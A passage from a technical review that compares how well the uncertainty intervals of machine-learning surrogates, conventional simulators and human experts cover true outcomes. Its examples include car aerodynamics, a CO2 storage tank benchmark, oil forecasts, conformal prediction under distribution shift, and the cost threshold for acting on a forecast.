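| Scaled by estimated error, all points pooled | 90.3% | 0.0387 | 15 of 50 | 84.1% |
| Scaled by estimated error, one score per car | 92.8% | 0.0437 | 6 of 50 | 87.8% |

Pooling all points gave the narrowest intervals and almost exactly the stated coverage overall, but 15 of the 50 cars fell short of that coverage. Scoring by car is meant to cover at least 90% of the points on nine cars in ten, which allows about five failures in 50, and six cars failed. The uniform intervals had the fewest failures because they were wider than necessary, probably because their width came from networks trained on 300 cars, which made larger errors than the final network trained on 400.

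Results for friction along the surface were similar. With pooled calibration, the intervals covered 90.2% to 90.3% of points and were 25% to 27% narrower than uniform ones. Penalizing abrupt changes in the estimated error between neighbouring points during training also narrowed the intervals by 6% to 8% and changed coverage by at most 0.15 percentage points.

The estimated errors were larger around wheels, mirrors and sharp edges, but Jia and colleagues do not report coverage for individual regions of the car. Coverage near a wheel arch could therefore be below 90% even on a car that meets the target overall. They also warn that coverage may fail for shapes far from those in the data.

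### What each field can check against

Jia and colleagues tested their surrogate against the simulator that generated its training data. Subsurface researchers can do the same for forward predictions, and they already have the data. Han and colleagues held out 500 simulations, enough to estimate the coverage of 90% intervals for a given well and date with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for the 50 test cars. A lack of test cases therefore does not explain why there are few coverage results for forward surrogates.

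Testing a posterior takes more work because each artificial truth needs its own assimilation. Assimilating 100 truths with the ensemble smoother and the full simulator, at 80 hours each, would take 11 months. The surrogate and the faster of the two Monte Carlo methods would take about three hours per truth, or less than two weeks in total. Like simulation-based calibration, this test could not reveal a flawed prior.

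The fields differ most in how fully predictions can be checked against measurements. A carmaker can measure the drag of a physical model in a wind tunnel, which would test the simulator and the surrogate together, although Jia and colleagues compared with simulations only. An aquifer operator can compare forecast water levels with measurements at wells, but nobody can measure the conductivity of every cell between the wells. For carbon dioxide, the nearest equivalent to a wind tunnel is a laboratory tank, where research groups have forecast the flow before seeing the result.

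## Do human experts and conventional models state their uncertainty any better?

The 90% intervals of a seismic velocity network contained the true value at only about 42% of points on unfamiliar geology. Whether that should rule out the network depends on how well geologists, engineers and ordinary simulators perform without it. Judging that requires cases where someone later learned the truth, and the tank of sand is the best controlled of these.

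### Nine groups forecast one tank

FluidFlower is a nearly three-metre-wide laboratory rig at the University of Bergen that imitates a carbon dioxide store. The Bergen team filled it with six kinds of sand to make permeable layers, fine-grained seals and three fault-like structures, then saturated it with water. Over five hours they injected about 8.5 grams of carbon dioxide through two ports, and tracked the carbon dioxide with photographs for five days. They ran the experiment five times, and the runs agreed closely.

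Nine academic groups forecast the result with conventional simulators, which solve the equations for gas and water flowing through sand. They had photographs of the layers and measurements of each sand's permeability and porosity. For three months the groups had no contact with one another or with the Bergen team. They then saw one another's forecasts, met several times over the next three months, and submitted final versions before seeing the experiment. Under the protocol in FluidFlower's *International benchmark study*, the groups were to give both quantitative and qualitative confidence intervals.

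The groups forecast the peak pressure at two sensors, the time when free gas in the main storage region would peak, and the time when heavy, carbon dioxide-rich water would start to sink in fingers. They also forecast how much gas and dissolved carbon dioxide two regions would hold after three days, and how much would enter the seal by the end. For each quantity they gave a median and a range from P10 to P90. The true value should fall within this range 80% of the time, below it 10% of the time, and above it 10% of the time.

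Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally assessing the uncertainty of forecasts of geological carbon storage*, found no bias for or against the technology, but the forecast ranges were too narrow to capture the measured results. Menke and colleagues add that for most quantities the groups' ranges did not overlap. If all nine groups' ranges were separate, at least eight would miss the measured value. When two ranges did not overlap, each group gave the other's range at most a 10% chance of containing the measured value, even after three months of discussion.

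The groups' median forecast for dissolved carbon dioxide in the harder of the two regions was very close to the measured average, although the individual forecasts were widely scattered. For the mass that entered the seal, the median was only about half the measured figure. Combining the forecasts therefore helped where the groups' errors differed but failed where most of them erred in the same direction, as also happens with an ensemble of networks.

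The groups' median pressure forecasts were within about 10 millibars of the measured average, but only two groups expected the peak to vary much between runs. It did vary, because the tank was open to the air and atmospheric pressure in Bergen changes by more than 50 millibars over a winter, a range the groups could have looked up.

When asked to describe their confidence in words, the participants recognised that their own and other people's ranges were too narrow, so they had doubts that they had left out of their numbers. According to Nordbotten and colleagues, they did not realise how far too narrow the ranges were.

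In SPE11, a larger Society of Petroleum Engineers comparison, many teams simulated the same precisely specified storage cases. Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues analysed the submissions and concluded that unreported human choices in setting up, running and reporting the simulations mattered at least as much as the computational choices that teams reported. A single team's uncertainty interval would normally leave out the variation that comes from such human choices.

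### 412 readings of one seismic section

Conventional seismic interpretation depends on human choices too. In *What do you think this is?*, Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007) generated a synthetic seismic section from a computer-built geological model and asked geoscientists to interpret a printed copy. The model contained a fault that had formed as the crust stretched and then moved the other way under compression, which geologists call inversion. They collected 412 interpretations at conferences, workshops and universities.

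Only 21% of the answers showed inversion anywhere in the section, and 23% marked the three main fault strands. The most common answer, at 26%, was thrusting, which involves compression alone. Bond and colleagues conclude that 79% of participants applied the wrong concept, but that figure includes the 32% whose answers were too unclear to classify. Among the classifiable answers, 31% were right.

Participants with more than 15 years of experience gave a wrong answer as often as students did (76% in both groups). Two professionals in the experienced group marked the same features as faults, although the model had no faults there. The specialist in thrusts drew thrust faults, and the specialist in extension drew extensional ones.

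Across the whole group, speciality had a weaker effect than that pair suggests. Thrust specialists chose thrusting 29% of the time, against 27% for others. Inversion specialists chose inversion 25% of the time, against 20% for others. Not all of these differences were statistically significant.

How people worked mattered more. Bond and colleagues counted how many techniques each person used, such as tracing layers, marking faults or sketching how the structure had evolved. The share of correct answers was 13% with one technique, 25% with two and 52% with three. Both people who used four were right. Only 31 people used three techniques, and better geologists may use more techniques, so the figures do not prove that using more techniques improves answers.

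The test was harder than real work in some respects. Participants did not know where in the world the section came from, could not collect more data, and had to give a single answer although several were geologically sound. Nobody asked them how confident they were, so the study measures disagreement rather than calibration. It does show how much a company loses by keeping only one interpretation. Thrusting made up 38% of the classifiable answers and inversion 31%, so a team that kept the whole set would still have the true structure in its analysis. A network trained on one interpreter's labels would learn only that person's concept.

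### Norwegian oil forecasts against later production

Oil companies state their uncertainty as numerical ranges, and in Norway the regulator keeps them. Operators report a yearly forecast with a mean, a P10 and a P90 when they commit money to a field. In *Production Forecasting*, Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues compared these forecasts with actual output over the first four years of production. To remove the effect of late starts, they counted from the year each field began producing.

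Of the 32 fields with usable ranges, 10 (31%) produced an amount inside the stated 80% range. Nineteen fell below P10, where a calibrated forecaster would expect about three. If the fields were independent, the sampling error would be about 7 percentage points, so 31% is far too low to be chance.

*Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) extended the data to 71 fields. The table combines both studies, and the figures for the second are approximate.

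| Outcome | Calibrated forecast | Bratvold and colleagues, 32 fields, four years | Nesvold and Bratvold, 71 fields, two years | Nesvold and Bratvold, 66 fields, four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below P10 | 10% | 59% | Almost 60% | 40% |
| Inside the range | 80% | 31% | 25–30% | 50% |
| Above P90 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Part of the difference between the two four-year results may come from how the ranges were calculated. Bratvold and colleagues built each four-year range by adding the variances of the yearly forecasts, which treats the years as independent. But a reservoir that underperforms in one year tends to underperform in the others. If each year has a standard deviation of 1 million cubic metres, the four-year figure is 2 million when the errors are independent and 4 million when they are perfectly correlated. The method could therefore have made some ranges as little as half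 as wide as the operators intended. Nesvold and Bratvold mostly used the operators' own cumulative forecasts, which avoid this problem. Early official guidelines also did not define which probabilities the low and high estimates should represent, so some companies may not have meant them as P10 and P90.

Even the more favourable figure of 50% is far below 80%. The forecasts were also too high on average, with output in years two to five at about 80% of the mean forecast. When Nesvold and Bratvold shifted every forecast down to correct this, the share of outcomes inside the ranges hardly changed. Fewer fields fell below P10, but the number above P90 rose by about as much.

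Neither study found improvement over time. Between 1995 and 2017, the yearly number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%, while the share of outcomes inside the forecast ranges stayed flat or fell slightly. Bratvold and colleagues point out that over the same period, seven-day weather forecasts became as accurate as five-day ones had been.

### A forecast from 19 abandoned fields

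Nesvold and Bratvold also compared the operators' forecasts with those from a simple statistical method. They averaged the shapes of the production histories of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields, giving more weight to fields similar in size to the new one. They scaled the result to the new field's expected total output, then multiplied it by 0.4 for P10 and 1.6 for P90. These forecasts had almost no optimistic bias, and their ranges contained about the right share of outcomes.

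The method still relied on experts because the operator supplied the expected total. The two multipliers were rough estimates from past data, so the good coverage is weaker evidence than a strict test on unseen fields would be. A related method, which multiplies the operator's forecast by factors fitted to other fields, has been tested this way. For an early cumulative forecast of 10 million cubic metres, typical factors would give a mean of 8 million and a range of 3 to 12 million. On fields left out of the fitting, the corrected forecasts had close to the stated coverage.

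Fitting separate factors to the operators' P10 and P90 worked hardly any better than starting from the mean alone. The range, which takes more work to produce than the mean, thus added almost no usable information.

Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, tested whether 16 features, including field size, water depth, oil price and reservoir complexity, could show in advance which forecasts to distrust. Random forests, support vector machines and other standard learning methods predicted the forecast errors no better than the average error of the training fields did. With about 70 fields, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but probably not a strong one.

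### Can experts explain, revise and answer for their forecasts?

Coverage figures do not measure some human abilities, such as judging when to overrule a simulation. In FluidFlower, several groups' simulations never reached the threshold that defined the start of fingering. Some of those groups evidently set the simulation aside and gave a time from their own judgement. The median of the submitted times was close to the later of the two experimental estimates. Experts can also give reasons that a colleague could challenge, which a network that returns only a number and an interval does not do.

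Engineers blame production shortfalls on complex reservoirs, poor data or bad luck, but Nesvold and Bratvold found no link between forecast errors and the characteristics that make a field difficult, and they warn of hindsight bias in such explanations. They also cite a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace in which project teams rated 75% of their forecasts good or excellent. Output relative to forecast looked the same for those projects as for the ones rated fair or poor. By contrast, the spread among carbon storage surrogates did correlate with their errors.

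Forecasters can be held accountable only if someone keeps their forecasts and compares them with the outcomes. Nesvold and Bratvold observe that on large projects the forecasters and decision makers have often moved on before production starts. Incentives can also distort forecasts. Bratvold and colleagues found more optimism in forecasts made after oil prices had been low, when a project needs higher expected output to win approval, and suggest that some overstatement may be deliberate. The oil price three years earlier accounted for 57% of the variation in the forecast error, but the researchers had smoothed the errors over time, which can make a correlation look stronger than it is. The people who choose a neural network's training data and report its results may also be competing for a budget.

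Human overconfidence is not inevitable. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* describes a three-year tournament in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, and by 1% with training and teamwork. The organisers structured the questions and learned the outcomes, whereas an oil company may wait years to learn the outcome of a forecast.

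Geologists could at least make their judgements easier to score by using words tied to probabilities. *Improving the Practice of Geology through Explicit Inclusion of Scientific Uncertainty* (2023) sets out a scale that runs from "permissive" (below 25%) to "compelling" (above 75%). If a geologist labels 100 faults "suggestive" (25 to 50%), between 25 and 50 of them should exist.

### Experts and a network on the same task

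The experts' intervals were also too narrow, so narrow intervals alone are a weaker reason to reject a network. This does not show that networks do better, because the tests differ. The operators forecast real fields years ahead, while most tests of networks use synthetic ground truth, and coverage of points in a velocity model is not comparable with coverage of oil fields. On the synthetic aquifer, a conventional method, the iterative smoother, produced intervals with far better coverage than the deep ensemble's.

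A fair comparison would give both sides the same information and score their intervals against the same outcomes. Lu, Saló-Salgado and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Inferring Multiphase Flow Dynamics in Porous Media*, come close to this with a medium-sized FluidFlower rig. Experts had earlier adjusted a simulator by hand, over a few runs, until it matched selected plume areas and the times when fingers reached certain points. Lu and colleagues trained a network to imitate the simulator and run about a million times faster, then used it to search for parameters that fitted the whole series of images. They then ran the simulator with each set of parameters.

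The network-assisted version matched the plume better around the fault and at its tail for much of the experiment. The manual version generally did better in the two regions with fingers, where the experts had used the fingers' timing as a target. The network-assisted search used far more of the data, so the gain cannot be credited to the network alone. Lu and colleagues compared how well the two versions fitted the images. That comparison does not show which version's uncertainty was better calibrated.

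Menke and colleagues propose a benchmark that could test this. Participants would receive a set of SPE11-type models and a budget for sensors, and would decide where to put the sensors and how to update their forecasts as readings arrived. Organisers would score them on leakage scenarios kept secret until the end, based on detection time, false alarms and the coverage of their pressure and plume intervals. Teams could enter with either neural networks or conventional simulators.

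## What happens to the intervals outside the training conditions?

A network that interprets a new basin, or forecasts the life of an engine with an unfamiliar fault, works outside its training conditions. Most tests of prediction intervals give little information about such cases because analysts split one data set at random into training and test cases. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven public engineering data sets, using three increasingly severe splits between training and test cases.

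The mildest is the usual *random split*. In the *overlapping shift*, test cases cluster at one end of a physical variable, such as air temperature, but the training cases still span its full range. If a case lies *z* standard deviations above the average of that variable, its chance of joining the training pool is

$$\Pr(\text{training}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}}$$

This gives 82% for a case one standard deviation below the average and 18% for a case one above. In the *hard shift*, the training data doesn't include the test conditions.

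| Data set | Cases | Quantity predicted | Training conditions, hard shift | Test conditions, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,030 | Strength | Cured for up to 28 days | Cured for longer |
| Building energy | 768 | Heating load | Glazing ratio up to 25% | Glazing ratio of 40% |
| Power plant | 9,568 | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | 308 | Drag of the hull in water | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
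| Ship turbine | 11,934 | Compressor wear | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Jet engines | 45,351 | Remaining life | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | 7,344 | Carbon monoxide | Before 1 December 2004 | From that date |

The first five are extrapolations. In the jet engine and air quality data sets, the inputs look much the same before and after the shift, but the relation between input and output changes. Lawal and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds and tuned it on training data only, as an engineer would have to before using it.

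### Coverage at the three steps

On the random split, the 95% intervals from the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test cases on every data set. The table gives averages over the seven data sets, with interval widths as shares of the full range of true values.

| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Worst group, overlapping shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
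| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees, bell curve (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees, quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
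| Quantile neural network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal on boosted trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantiles on boosted trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformalised quantiles on boosted trees | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of the cases it answered | 0.36 |

The 11 methods that always return an interval covered between 40% and 75% of cases under hard shift. Their average coverage was 46% on the five extrapolations, where individual results ranged from 0% to 100%, and 81% on the jet engine and air quality sets.

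Coverage fell most where the predictions got worse. The typical error grew 1.4-fold on the power plant data and 70-fold on the yacht data, and across all pairs of method and data set, error growth and lost coverage had a rank correlation of 0.74. Choosing the most accurate method would not have helped, because the three methods with the smallest errors under hard shift covered only 40% to 55% of cases. Their intervals stayed narrow while their errors grew.

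No method was consistently best. A test on the rankings found no systematic difference under hard shift (p = 0.63), but with seven data sets it could have detected only a large one. All four conformal methods used boosted trees or a Gaussian process as the base model. The comparison therefore shows how conformal calibration fails with those models, but it did not directly test a conformal wrapper around a neural network.

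### Frozen trees, wide Gaussian processes and timid ensembles

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives one answer per box. Any input beyond the last division falls into the outermost box, so the prediction and its interval stop changing there. In the building data, heating load rises with the amount of glass. Averaged over buildings, the random forest and the conformalised trees predicted 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%. The true average was 25.4. The intervals from every tree-based method contained the true value for between 2% and 4% of these buildings, and for none of the fast yachts.

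Conformal calibration could not fix this. It sets the interval width from errors on buildings with up to 25% glazing, where the trees are accurate, and then applies that width to inaccurate predictions outside that range.

Gaussian processes fail differently. Their intervals correctly widen away from the data, but the chosen covariance function determines how much. With the common squared-exponential function, the Gaussian process covered every fast-ship case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the entire range of true values, too wide to be useful to a ship's engineer. Tuning on slower ships selected a covariance function that allows rougher curves, and coverage fell from 100% to 80%, or from 100% to 54% for the conformal version. The same change on the building data raised coverage from 8% to 48%, and from 25% to 72% for the conformal version. Nothing in the training data indicated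 whether the change would raise or lower coverage.

Under hard shift, deep ensembles tended to give wider intervals to cases with larger errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 over the data sets, but their 95% intervals covered only 60% of cases. If errors follow a bell curve, those intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. Widening them all by one multiplier might then recover much of the coverage while keeping the ranking. Lawal and colleagues did not test this, and the right multiplier would differ from one new condition to the next. The networks also made large errors beyond the training data, where ReLU networks extrapolate in a straight line. On average, the deep ensemble and the quantile network had the largest point errors under hard shift.

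### When the method declines to answer

For a 95% interval, weighted conformal prediction abstains when the new case's own weight is more than 5% of the total. Lawal and colleagues measured how often this happens. In the table, the effective number is the effective sample size of the reweighted calibration set.

| Data set | Effective number, overlapping shift | Abstained | Effective number, hard shift | Abstained | Coverage of answered cases |
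|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Building energy | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% | None answered |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% | None answered |
| Ship turbine | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% | None answered |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolations. It had no calibration cases in the new region, so any finite interval there would have been a guess.

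Under overlapping shift, abstention tracked the effective number, which reweighting shrinks. In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights, but for six data sets the sampling formula above gives them exactly. The method abstained slightly more often with the exact weights than with the estimated ones (28% against 26%), so the cause was a shortage of relevant cases, not errors in the estimated weights. The effective number did not always predict abstention, however. On the ship data it was still 86 under hard shift, but the method abstained every time because each new case lay so far outside the old speeds that its own weight exceeded the limit.

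Weighting helped on the six sets where the conditions overlapped. Conformalised quantiles without weights covered 91% of cases on average and 83% in the worst group, while the weighted version covered 95% and 92% of the cases it answered. But its intervals can still be unreliable when it does answer. On old concrete, it answered about eight cases per run and covered 67% of them. Coverage on answered cases should also be reported with the abstention rate, since a method could reach almost any target by answering only the easy cases.

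### Same readings, different answers

The weights compare only the inputs. Suppose a given reading from a cheap sensor corresponds to 2 milligrams of carbon monoxide per cubic metre in autumn and to 3 in winter, because cold air and ageing have changed the sensor. If each reading is equally common in both seasons, every weight is 1, and the weighted interval is the same as the unweighted one. An interval of 2 ± 0.7 then excludes the true value of 3 every time in winter, and the method does not abstain.

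The air quality data come from such a sensor, which stood beside a certified instrument on an Italian city road. At most 1.6% of the winter cases fell outside the training range on any single input. Lawal and colleagues tracked monthly coverage for one run. From December to March, coverage stayed between 69% and 74% for the Gaussian process, 77% and 84% for the deep ensemble, and 86% and 93% for conformalised quantiles. All of them had covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from the earlier months, so they would all have passed a check in November. The weighted method did well on the 32% of winter cases and 63% of jet engine cases for which it gave an answer, but its construction did not guarantee this.

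Reweighting can also lower coverage. Liu (2026), in *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*, predicted the remaining capacity of 124 lithium battery cells. Liu calibrated 90% intervals on cells tested in 2017, and they covered 79.9% of measurements on cells tested in 2018 under other charging protocols. Liu then gave more weight to 2017 cells that resembled each new cell early in its life, and coverage dropped to 57.5%. Cells that were similar early in life did not have prediction errors of similar size. With capacity measured in absolute units, reweighting made little difference (80.5% against 81.0%), so the loss of coverage depends on how the analyst sets up the problem.

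Engineers who monitor bridges also face changing conditions. The review *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025) describes how temperature, season and traffic alter an undamaged structure's signals and can mask early deterioration. It covers methods that align signals from different conditions so that a damage detector works in all of them. Coverage tests of prediction intervals under such shifts appear to be rare in both structural monitoring and geotechnical engineering.

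### Whole engines, batteries and wells

Coverage can fail without any shift in conditions if the analyst calibrates on the wrong unit, as in the earlier jet engine example. On new engines from the same population, split conformal intervals covered 96% of flights when calibrated on whole unseen engines and 90% when calibrated on randomly chosen flights. In the worst band of remaining life, coverage was 90% with the first method and 78% with the second. The intervals calibrated on random flights were also about a quarter narrower, so an engineer who compared only widths would have preferred them.

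Holding out whole units protects average coverage across units, but coverage can still be very low for some of them. Liu kept calibration and test cells separate. Over five random splits, 90% intervals typically covered 90.6% of all measurements but only 64% of those in the worst cell, and coverage was below 85% in 28% of the cells. On another standard split of the same data, the intervals for one cell contained the true value for only 1.4% of its 148 measurements. The intervals had the same width for every cell, and nearly all the misses were in cells with unusually large errors.

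In a gas field, a network's porosity intervals could cover 90% of all readings but almost none in one well. An analyst should therefore report coverage for each well, and give the worst well's coverage alongside the average. *Out-of-Sample Hydrocarbon Production Forecasting* (2025) puts split conformal intervals around oil production forecasts and counts the test points that fall outside them. Readings from one well share errors, so that count does not show what coverage to expect in the next well. *MCMC-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Generative Inference for Spatially Varying Coefficient Models* (2026) notes that spatially dependent data are not exchangeable, so neighbouring wells may not be either.

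Liu tried to repair the intervals by giving more weight to similar cells, which raised coverage at the 10th percentile of cells from 75% to 83% when conditions had not shifted. The gain depended on the number of different batteries in the calibration set, and extra measurements on the same batteries added little. By the same logic, a company with 20 wells would gain more from logging a 21st than from sampling the existing wells more densely.

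Seismic networks can be tested by holding out whole surveys. With five surveys, an analyst can train on four, measure interval coverage on the fifth, and repeat until each has been left out once. Five coverage measurements are too few for any guarantee, but they would show whether coverage drops by two percentage points or by fifty.

### Steel and reactor tests

Lawal and colleagues tested only networks with two hidden layers, on data sets with four to 15 inputs and at most 3,000 training cases. Three data sets came from simulators and one from a towing tank, and only the air quality set records a real deployment over time. In each set, the shift is defined by a single cut-off on one variable. A large network trained on seismic volumes might behave differently.

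Steel data show the same pattern. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% conformal intervals for the tensile strength of steel, also built on boosted trees, with four ways of choosing the test cases.

| Held out of training | Coverage | Mean width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families of grades | 76.1% | 385 |
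| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

A data source here is a laboratory or collection of records, the closest equivalent to a seismic survey. The intervals hardly widened as coverage fell sharply, so their width gave no useful warning. Volkov and colleagues also ran a simulation with 12 artificial groups, holding out two at random. Coverage averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points between runs, so a test on one new group can look reassuring or alarming by chance. They also point out that a shift in the inputs need not reduce coverage. For example, if a model's error is exactly 1 for every input, an interval of ±1 always contains the true value.

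In nuclear engineering, conformal intervals have also kept their coverage under familiar conditions. Kim and Yang (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction*, report that conformal intervals matched their target coverage on unseen measurements of how much irradiated metal swells. Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026), in *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, substantially narrowed conformal intervals for neutron reaction rates without losing coverage. They drew calibration and test cases from one set of 10,000 simulations of a fuel pin, so their test is equivalent to a random split.

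In a larger reactor study, *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict the heat flow at which boiling water suddenly stops cooling a surface. The networks were trained on experiments in single tubes and tested on 4,863 experiments with bundles of rods, which are much closer to real reactor fuel. In 33% of the bundle cases, the channel diameter exceeded that of any training tube. The diameter also had a different meaning, since in a bundle it describes the gap between rods.

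Error roughly doubled from tubes to bundles for both the network that did best on bundles and the standard lookup table that engineers use. The network's median error rose from 6.9% to 15.5%, and the table's rose from 11.9% to 23.5%.

This comparison covers single predictions, but it is also relevant to intervals. The network's predictions were within 25% of the true value in 88% of tube tests and 71% of bundle tests, and the table's were in 78% and 54%. The results support replacing the table with the network for bundles, but not assuming that a 25% error margin will hold as often for bundles as it does for tubes.

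### What the old data cannot settle

Suppose two groups of buildings need the same heat at every glazing ratio up to 25%, but at 40% one group needs 25 kilowatt-hours per square metre and the other needs 60. A method trained only on the lower ratios gets the same data for both groups, so it returns the same interval, say 20 to 30, which misses every building in the second group. Widening the interval to include 60 does not solve the problem, because a third group could need 100. To guarantee 95% coverage for every possible group, the method would have to return an infinite interval at least 95% of the time, however many buildings with low glazing ratios it was trained on.

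The argument also applies to a single sensor reading whose meaning has changed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that conformal prediction does not control extrapolation beyond the range of the calibration data. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025), researchers regard exchangeability as the weakest assumption that still allows valid and non-trivial predictions.

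Choosing a model on old data has the same weakness. Lawal and colleagues chose settings on held-out training cases, then compared them with the defaults on the test cases. The tuned models did better in 59% of comparisons on the random split, 58% under overlapping shift and 49%, no better than chance, under hard shift. Of the six reactor networks that Furlong and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest median error on tubes (5.1%) came fifth on bundles (21.8%), and the best on bundles had been fourth on tubes.

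### Physics, local measurements and feedback

Information about new conditions has to come from outside the old data, for example from physics. If heating load always rises with glazing, the average at 40% glazing must be at least the 22.8 found at 25%. This sets the lower end of an interval but not the upper end. If each extra percentage point of glazing also adds at most 0.3, the upper end is 27.3, and the interval contains the true average of 25.4. The interval is reliable only if the assumed limit of 0.3 is correct.

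Evidence on whether adding physics to a model helps is mixed. Volkov and colleagues added quantities from metallurgy to the inputs and tested on unseen steel families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, one boosted-tree model's score rose from −0.03 to 0.22, and another's fell from 0.24 to 0.10. In a separate laboratory test with four steel grades, the model that had improved did worse with the added inputs.

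Furlong and colleagues used *hybrid* networks, which learn a correction to an existing formula or table. Three networks with the same inputs had median errors between 6.9% and 7.7% on tubes. On bundles, the error was 15.5% for the network that corrected the lookup table, 20.2% for the network without any physics, and 28.7% for the network that corrected an older formula. The older formula was poor on bundles, and the correction learned on tubes did not fix this.

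Adding physics to a neural network has a clearer benefit when training data are scarce. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a test with nine training points, in which an ordinary network had a 48% error and the hybrid models had errors below 6.4%. That test did not include new conditions.

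An engineer can specify how large a shift to prepare for instead of relying on a physical law. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) allow every conformal score to move by up to a small amount ε and a share ρ of cases to change without limit. For the 19 porosity wells in the earlier example, the 90% interval was ± 4.6 points. Setting ρ = 5% raises this to the 95% error, 7.1, and setting ε = 1 adds another point, giving ± 8.1. At ρ = 10%, the interval becomes infinite. They tested the method on images, where related data can suggest values for ε and ρ, but an operator entering an unfamiliar basin would have to guess them.

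The most direct remedy is to take measurements under the new conditions. Liu built 90% intervals from 41 of the 124 cells and applied them to eight cells of another chemistry from another laboratory, where they covered 28.6% of measurements. When Liu instead trained on three of the new cells, calibrated on four and tested on the eighth, rotating through all eight, coverage averaged 93.3%, although it was only 69% in the worst cell. In a new gas field, a finite 90% interval would require nine wells for calibration, and the network would need additional wells for training.

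*Online* recalibration uses outcomes as they arrive. After each outcome, a common rule updates the permitted miss rate *a*:

$$a_{new} = a + \gamma\,(\alpha - miss)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and *miss* is 1 if the last interval failed and 0 if it held. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a failure lowers *a* by 0.95 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05, so 19 successes offset one failure. Six failures in a row would push *a* from 5% to below zero, making the next interval infinite. The rule controls the share of misses over a long period but does not guarantee coverage on any single day. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) combines such feedback with outcomes from other units, which could suit a new well in a field that is already producing.

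How well this works depends on how soon the true values become known. The roadside sensor could be corrected hourly, but only while the certified instrument stays beside it. Volkov and colleagues suggest an alarm when the recent coverage of 90% intervals drops below 85%. If coverage is computed over the last 20 outcomes, a method with true 90% coverage would set off the alarm about 13% of the time by chance, and a model with the 37.6% coverage found on new steel sources would almost always set it off. A storage operator could run such an alarm on pressure forecasts if a gauge in the well reports daily, but for leakage there would be almost no outcomes to count.

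## How does an uncertainty estimate change what an engineer should do?

An interval that fails in a new basin does harm only if it leads someone to choose a worse action. Measuring that harm requires the cost of each action as well as the forecast. In the earlier example, an operator's network forecasts a peak pressure of 27 MPa below a caprock that fractures at 30 MPa. Suppose that exceeding 30 MPa would cost 100 million dollars, and that cutting the injection rate now would eliminate the risk but cost 2 million dollars in delayed storage.

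### The cost threshold

The *expected loss* of an action is its average cost over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the chance of passing 30 MPa, continuing at the present rate costs 100*p* on average, and cutting costs 2 for certain. An operator who wants the lowest average cost should cut when

$$p > \frac{C}{L} = \frac{2}{100} = 2\%$$

where *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the loss it prevents. If the forecast's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance is

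$$p = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{30-27}{\sigma}\right)$$

with Φ as the cumulative bell curve. In the table, costs are in millions of dollars. The last column gives the most that the operator should pay to learn the true peak in advance.

| Standard deviation (MPa) | 90% interval (MPa) | Chance of passing 30 MPa | Average cost of continuing | Cheaper action | Value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
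| 1.0 | 25.4 to 28.6 | 0.13% | 0.13 | Continue | 0.13 |
| 1.46 | 24.6 to 29.4 | 2.0% | 2.0 | Either | 1.96 |
| 1.7 | 24.2 to 29.8 | 3.9% | 3.9 | Cut | 1.92 |
| 2.0 | 23.7 to 30.3 | 6.7% | 6.7 | Cut | 1.87 |
| 3.0 | 22.1 to 31.9 | 15.9% | 15.9 | Cut | 1.68 |

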